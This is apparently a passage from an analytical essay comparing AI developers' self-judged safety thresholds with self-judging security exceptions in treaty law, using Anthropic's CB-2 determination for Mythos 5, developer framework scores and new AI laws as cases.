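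Each company received a score between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion. A bare mention earned 10 per cent, and a thorough commitment with minor gaps earned 75. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher made the first assessment of governance, another made the first assessment of everything else, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores.

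| Developer | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median score was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most developers could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

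Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model, but the companies scored much lower on having anyone check that decision. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior risk officer was also zero. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept. Without such a definition, a critic who thinks a release was reckless has no stated limit to hold the company to.

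The low totals need some care because the benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their rules, and nuclear regulators did not leave operators to write their own. The scores also measure what companies promise in one document, so a company with good practices but a vague framework would score badly, while one that broke detailed promises would score well. Other rankings differ for this reason. AI Lab Watch, which considers more kinds of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas this study placed Meta slightly ahead. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

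Anthropic's score is out of date because it is for version 2.2 of its policy. Version 3 would probably lose marks for dropping the pause commitment and gain some for its new rules on outside review.

### Outside checks in law and in pledges

Since 2024, lawmakers and AI companies have introduced several outside checks. They differ in whether outsiders can question a company's determination or only what the company discloses about it.

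| Check | Status in October 2026 | What outsiders can review |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Whether a model poses systemic risk, and how the developer manages that risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | The developer's framework and its report on each model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whether the developer published a framework, followed it and described it truthfully |
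| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company's internal controls |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on terms the companies have still to settle |

The EU AI Act goes furthest in limiting developers' power to judge their own models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument, and can also classify a model on its own initiative. The developer can calculate the number of operations and others can estimate it, so the developer's opinion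 of its model does not decide the matter.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a small, efficient model can be more capable than a large, inefficient one. The Commission's classification brings a model under legal duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not determine whether the model is High or Critical under the company's own framework. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties by evaluating models itself, imposing fines and restricting a model's sale.

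Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, report on each covered model and, with some exceptions, use independent evaluators. The company still defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. But the AI Office can read the company's reasoning and challenge its decisions, so the Code does more than require disclosure.

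California's SB 53 mostly concerns disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear when a developer has violated its own framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a court would first have to reject OpenAI's interpretation of a document that OpenAI wrote. A developer also reduces its legal exposure by promising less, although it must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

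The California law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". This could let a court indirectly examine a developer's determination. If a company announced that its model had not reached a threshold while its own tests indicated otherwise, the attorney general could challenge the announcement. The company would then have to defend the announcement as both honest and reasonable, which is more than the WTO panel required of Russia's judgment that its measures were necessary. But the court would rule only on the statement and could not order the company to treat the model as dangerous.

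These laws may also not cover the most important promises. Anthropic adopted a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If California's duty to follow a framework applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic could depart from its more ambitious policy without breaking the law.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court review the decision to release. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban. The final law resembles California's. It creates a state office to oversee the law and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

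On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised further checks in an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company followed its procedures, so an auditor could approve a process that produced the wrong answer. Anthropic already pays for a review of this kind about once a year, and its policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

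Anthropic's policy also provides for a more thorough review, in which outside experts read an almost unredacted Risk Report and publish any disagreement with its reasoning. Anthropic must commission this review only if the report covers a model that the company has concluded can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The requirement therefore depends on another of the company's own threshold determinations. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewers.

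Embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company, might not have to wait for such a trigger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them on 12 September 2026 and committed his company to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would accept them too. These evaluators could see test results before the company made a determination, and notice if staff ignored an unfavourable result. Their influence would depend largely on whether they could tell anyone. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since promised this to the reviewers of its Risk Reports, who may publish anything except confidential information.

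## How far the treaty record applies to AI developers

Stelling and colleagues compared safety frameworks with practice in other high-risk industries. Treaties are a closer comparison in one respect, because a government that invokes a security exception judges its own case, as a developer does. But the government is already bound and claims that it may depart from its obligation, while a developer usually decides whether its duty has begun. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original commitments as "if-then", meaning that Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded certain capability levels. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has exceeded those levels.

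### Leaving a duty and starting one

The difference is logically small, since "keep your market open except in an emergency" and "keep your market open if there is no emergency" are the same rule. It matters a good deal in practice because a government stays bound by its obligation until it invokes the exception, while a developer's safety commitments don't apply until it decides that its model has crossed a threshold. A government that invokes an exception also has to do something visible, such as stopping trucks at a border. If a developer wrongly decides that its model is below a threshold, outsiders see only an ordinary product release.

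The burden of proof also differs. A government that invokes an exception has to prove that the emergency exists, whereas a critic who thinks a developer has missed a threshold has to prove that the model is dangerous, usually without seeing the full test results. A developer can take on this burden itself, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it began to require "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) no longer contains that requirement.

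The French reservation in *Norwegian Loans* is the treaty provision most like a capability threshold, because under it a government's own determination meant that the duty to appear in court never arose. Other clauses in developers' safety frameworks are more like security exceptions, because they release a developer from something it has already promised.

| Clause | What the developer judges | Nearest treaty provision | What outsiders can see |
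|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Whether its duty has begun | The French reservation in *Norwegian Loans* | The test results it publishes |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Whether it may weaken its safeguards | GATT Article XXI(b), with listed triggers | The rival's release and OpenAI's announcement |
| Anthropic's commitment to delay | Whether the delay may end | A security exception with no list of triggers | Very little |
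| Anthropic's redactions | Whether it may withhold part of a Risk Report | GATT Article XXI(a) | That it has withheld something, and usually a brief reason |

OpenAI's clause is the closest match to the GATT exception, since others can confirm whether its trigger has been met. Anthropic's commitment to delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a sincere belief that it has lost that lead is enough to end the commitment. However, Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report and aims to justify it briefly, while a government relying on Article XXI(a) of the GATT doesn't have to do either.

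### The 2019 panel's steps applied to Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had extra safeguards and went to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 was available to vetted users. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One of these, CB-1, covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the company treats Mythos 5 as having reached it.

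In the system card for the two models, Anthropic says a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the human experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. That is, a well-resourced team could use the model to complete a whole project that would otherwise require recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". According to footnotes in the July policy, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the weapon would have to be capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19.

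Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross this threshold, but called the conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". A WTO panel hears only disputes between governments, so applying the 2019 panel's steps to this finding is a thought experiment that assumes a reviewer with jurisdiction and access to the evidence.

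The panel first asked which parts of the clause the words "it considers" governed. The CB-2 threshold has no such words and covers systems that "can" do certain things, whereas Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. A court that reasoned as the ICJ did in *Nicaragua* would review CB-2 in full, because Anthropic wrote self-judgment into one threshold and left it out of the other. Anthropic's policy gives company officers the "ultimate determination", but that provision settles who decides within the company, not whether a court can review the decision. The ICJ reviewed France's decision on the Borrel file even though French law left it to the investigating judge alone.

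The reviewer would then establish the facts. Many are easy to check, because Anthropic published its scores and outside experts graded some of the work. Mythos 5 did an RNA sequence modelling and design task that Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given to 57 skilled people. It scored above the 90th percentile of those people at predicting how well sequences would perform, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs.

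The strongest evidence that the model had reached CB-2 came from a defensive planning exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design protection against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalists' teams outscored all three specialists' teams, which Anthropic read as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

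Six teams are too few to settle that. If the model had made specialists and generalists equal, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. If the specialists had kept a modest advantage, this would have happened only somewhat less often.

A reviewer could confirm all these numbers and still not know whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic set a score it would consider notable on each automated test, and the model exceeded several of these scores. But Anthropic describes its CB-2 tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so no score would have counted as crossing the threshold. The 2019 panel could identify an emergency from two General Assembly resolutions, but a reviewer of the CB-2 decision would have to weigh the model's strengths against its weaknesses, as Anthropic did.

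The panel next asked whether Russia had explained itself well enough. Anthropic's explanation was far better than Russia's or the "bare reference" that the ICJ rejected in 2008. Anthropic gave two main reasons for finding that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold. The model recombined published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought new. It also had poor strategic judgment and sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. When five teams of three used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, every plan had critical gaps.

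These reasons pass the plausibility test. Developing a new weapon requires new ideas and the ability to notice when a plan is failing, so a model that is weak at both might well not replace a leading specialist. Anthropic also published the evidence against its own conclusion. It launched the public version with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A company looking for an excuse to avoid safeguards would be very unlikely to do that. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next model, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed, based on the public evidence.

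### The amendment of 26 May

A reviewer checking for good faith would look hardest at how the threshold was reworded. Anthropic revised it on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before publishing its finding, and said the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the earlier wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give such actors significant help without meeting the new threshold. Mythos 5 might therefore have crossed the old threshold.

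There is a decent argument for the change, because "significantly help" is vague and a good scientific library would arguably meet it. But Anthropic must have been testing Mythos 5 for some time before releasing it, and presumably had early results when it rewrote the test the model was about to face. The timing does not prove bad faith, but it gives a reviewer reason to ask for the drafts and internal messages, to see whether the idea for the new wording came before the results. In 2019 the panel gave some weight to Russia having acted under a law it had passed eight years before the emergency.

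The finding also spared Anthropic some embarrassment, although it had little effect on its safeguards. At CB-2 the company promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to a wider range of uses, which is roughly what it did for Fable 5 anyway. For the whole industry it recommends a stricter standard, under which a developer would need a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it. Yet Anthropic admitted that a determined state "could have a significant chance of accessing unsafeguarded Mythos 5 biological capabilities". If it had found the threshold crossed, it could hardly have avoided saying that it fell short of its own recommendation.

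### What a stricter test would ask

The plausibility test suits a clause in which treaty partners have agreed to leave a judgment to each other. There is good reason to ask more than plausibility of Anthropic, because the people who would suffer if it were honestly mistaken about biological weapons have made no such agreement.

A stricter reviewer could ask whether the company can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has sometimes used this standard itself. In 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). It also treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 because it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model has. It did not resolve doubt the same way at CB-2, where it placed the model "near the border" of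 the threshold but treated it as below. Anthropic could answer that treating every model near a border as having crossed it would only move the border, and that it applied extra protections anyway.

Some of its supporting reasons would also do badly under closer review:

- Anthropic says it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs work, and lists this among the limitations that count against CB-2. But not knowing whether a design works is no evidence that it fails.
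- It gives less weight to impressive results because getting the most from a model takes scientific expertise, experience with language models and repeated attempts. This is a good point about amateurs, but the threshold concerns a team that can afford to hire both kinds of expert.
- It concludes that the model does not replace "most forms of world-class human expertise", and that replacement may now be possible in a few areas. A team that lacked expertise only in one of those areas might no longer need to recruit anyone.

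The last of these depends partly on interpretation, because the threshold refers to the whole project from design to deployment. A reviewer would have to ask Anthropic which interpretation it used.

A stricter test would also look at how the company gathered its evidence. The outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 objected that the finding might rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three judging the model's help with chemical weapons. It estimated that the people who took the RNA test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score might understate its ability. Its main objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its claims about chemical and biological risk, although it had given other organisations access to the model to assess autonomy. Better reporting would help. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose that developers disclose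 what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions. Developers could also say before testing which results would change their minds.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has shown what a middle standard might look like. Anthropic gave it non-public material so that it could review part of the company's February Risk Report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not "adequately" support its conclusion. Adequate support is a stricter test than plausibility, but the reviewer does not have to decide the question afresh. It seems to be the best available standard for a threshold determination, because it leaves the technical judgment with the developer and requires the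 developer to justify it.

### Arguments for the comparison

The treaty cases are most useful as evidence that an outsider can review a decision without taking over the power to make it. A developer could say that only its staff understand its models, much as governments said for decades that only they could judge their own security. Panels still found ways to test governments' facts and reasons while leaving them to choose the measures. METR did something similar, and the imagined reviewer of Mythos 5 would too, since it could leave Anthropic to choose its own safeguards.

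The treaty record also supports using triggers that others can check, since most of the security claims that WTO panels rejected failed because the panels found no emergency. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how checkable a developer can make a trigger. One way to meet it is for automation to double the speed of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Progress at double speed would then mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

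Outsiders could roughly estimate a number like that. They would have more trouble judging the rest of the definition, which is whether automation plausibly caused much of the doubling. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on its capability index, against 158.9 for the best earlier version of its predecessor, which put the two models about equally far above the long-term trend. Anthropic took this as evidence against acceleration, but it also relied on internal measures, which it does not publish, of how much AI speeds up its research.

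*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the highest thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them, based on whether a model removes particular bottlenecks. Outsiders could check a judgment about one bottleneck more easily than a judgment about whether a model can replace a world-class specialist, because it is narrower. Mythos 5 would probably have triggered such a warning, and Anthropic would then have been required to add the extra classifiers that it added voluntarily.

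Anthropic's finding does not oblige it to keep protections that go beyond the CB-1 rules, so those protections may be at risk if voluntary restraint tends to weaken over time. For decades, governments rarely abused the GATT exception, but then they began to use it freely. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has already loosened biology safeguards on one public model this year. That may well be sensible, since the original filters blocked so much harmless biology. The argument from restraint is the weakest part of the comparison, because restraint in trade broke down before any panel had ruled, and there is little evidence that review has restored it.

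### Arguments against it

The most serious objection to applying the treaty record to AI developers is that a safety framework has no counterparty. A treaty is an exchange, so a government that abuses it can lose something. The United States, for example, dropped a claim against Bulgaria over the deaths of American citizens because Bulgaria could invoke the United States' own self-judging reservation. A developer makes its promise to the public, which gave nothing in exchange and so has nothing to withdraw.

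Reciprocity gave states a reason for caution, but it can have the opposite effect among AI developers. When one developer weakens its safeguards, a clause like OpenAI's may allow its rivals to weaken theirs, and the public bears the risks of both decisions.

Anthropic's employees are perhaps the closest equivalent to a treaty counterparty. The company promises to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of them, to accept anonymous reports of violations, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. But before July it had promised unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and it changed that promise unilaterally.

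Frameworks differ from treaties even more in who can amend them. A government cannot change Article XXI without the consent of many others, but Anthropic's board can change a threshold after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This flexibility has some merit, since the GATT's list of triggers still reflects the dangers of 1947 and AI developers know their first thresholds will be wrong. A compromise would be to let a developer amend a threshold at any time but require it to judge models already in testing by the old wording. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to judge Mythos 5 by the wording it dropped in May.

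Motive is also less useful evidence here than in trade disputes. A trade panel can grow suspicious when a security measure protects a steel industry that lobbied for it. An AI developer earns money from nearly every model it releases, so reviewers would learn very little from finding a commercial motive. They would have to rely on the quality of the developer's reasons.

Outside reviewers would depend heavily on evidence that the developer holds. The emergency in Ukraine was public knowledge, but for almost a year nobody outside Anthropic could have known about a gap in its biological safeguards. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, but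 its February Risk Report had overlooked these platforms, and in August the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The February rating was apparently sincere, so a review that tested only the company's honesty would have upheld it.

Whether a threshold is easier to judge than a security interest depends on the threshold. Two laboratories can run the same test on the same model, while nobody can repeat a diplomatic crisis. But no responsible reviewer can test directly whether a model would help someone build a new biological weapon, so the evidence on whether a model has reached CB-2 will always be indirect.

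These objections mostly raise doubts about whether anyone will review developers' decisions, not about whether review would work. Where a law provides a forum for review, as the EU AI Act does, the treaty cases are a useful guide to what a reviewer should ask. A purely voluntary framework is more like the arbitration treaties of the early 1900s, which left an aggrieved state with no tribunal to hear its complaint. Anthropic's Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, but The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not done so.

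### Lauterpacht's objection and a company's promise

Lauterpacht thought that a state has not bound itself at all if it alone decides whether it is bound. His argument applies more strongly to an AI company, which can rewrite the threshold as well as decide whether it has been crossed. Anthropic openly calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and describes its safety goals as "not hard commitments". Lauterpacht objected to governments that took credit for accepting a legal duty while keeping the right to avoid it. That objection has less force against a company that is open about the discretion it keeps.

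The treaty record applies more strongly when lawmakers build on developers' voluntary promises, as California has. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework, but its system card places the CB-2 threshold in both. If Anthropic's opinion settled whether a model had reached CB-2, the legal duty to apply the matching safeguards would begin only when the company chose.

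Lauterpacht would have treated the whole French acceptance as void, which would at least have stopped France from suing others while reserving the right to avoid being sued itself. That remedy would make matters worse with an AI developer, because voiding the developer's promise would only release the developer from it. The 2019 panel's remedy is more useful. It kept the GATT exception in force but refused to read it as leaving every question to the government. A court could do the same with CB-2, which is defined by what a model can do and does not mention what Anthropic believes. The company could prevent this by adding "if we determine" to the threshold, as it already has in its threshold for automated research.
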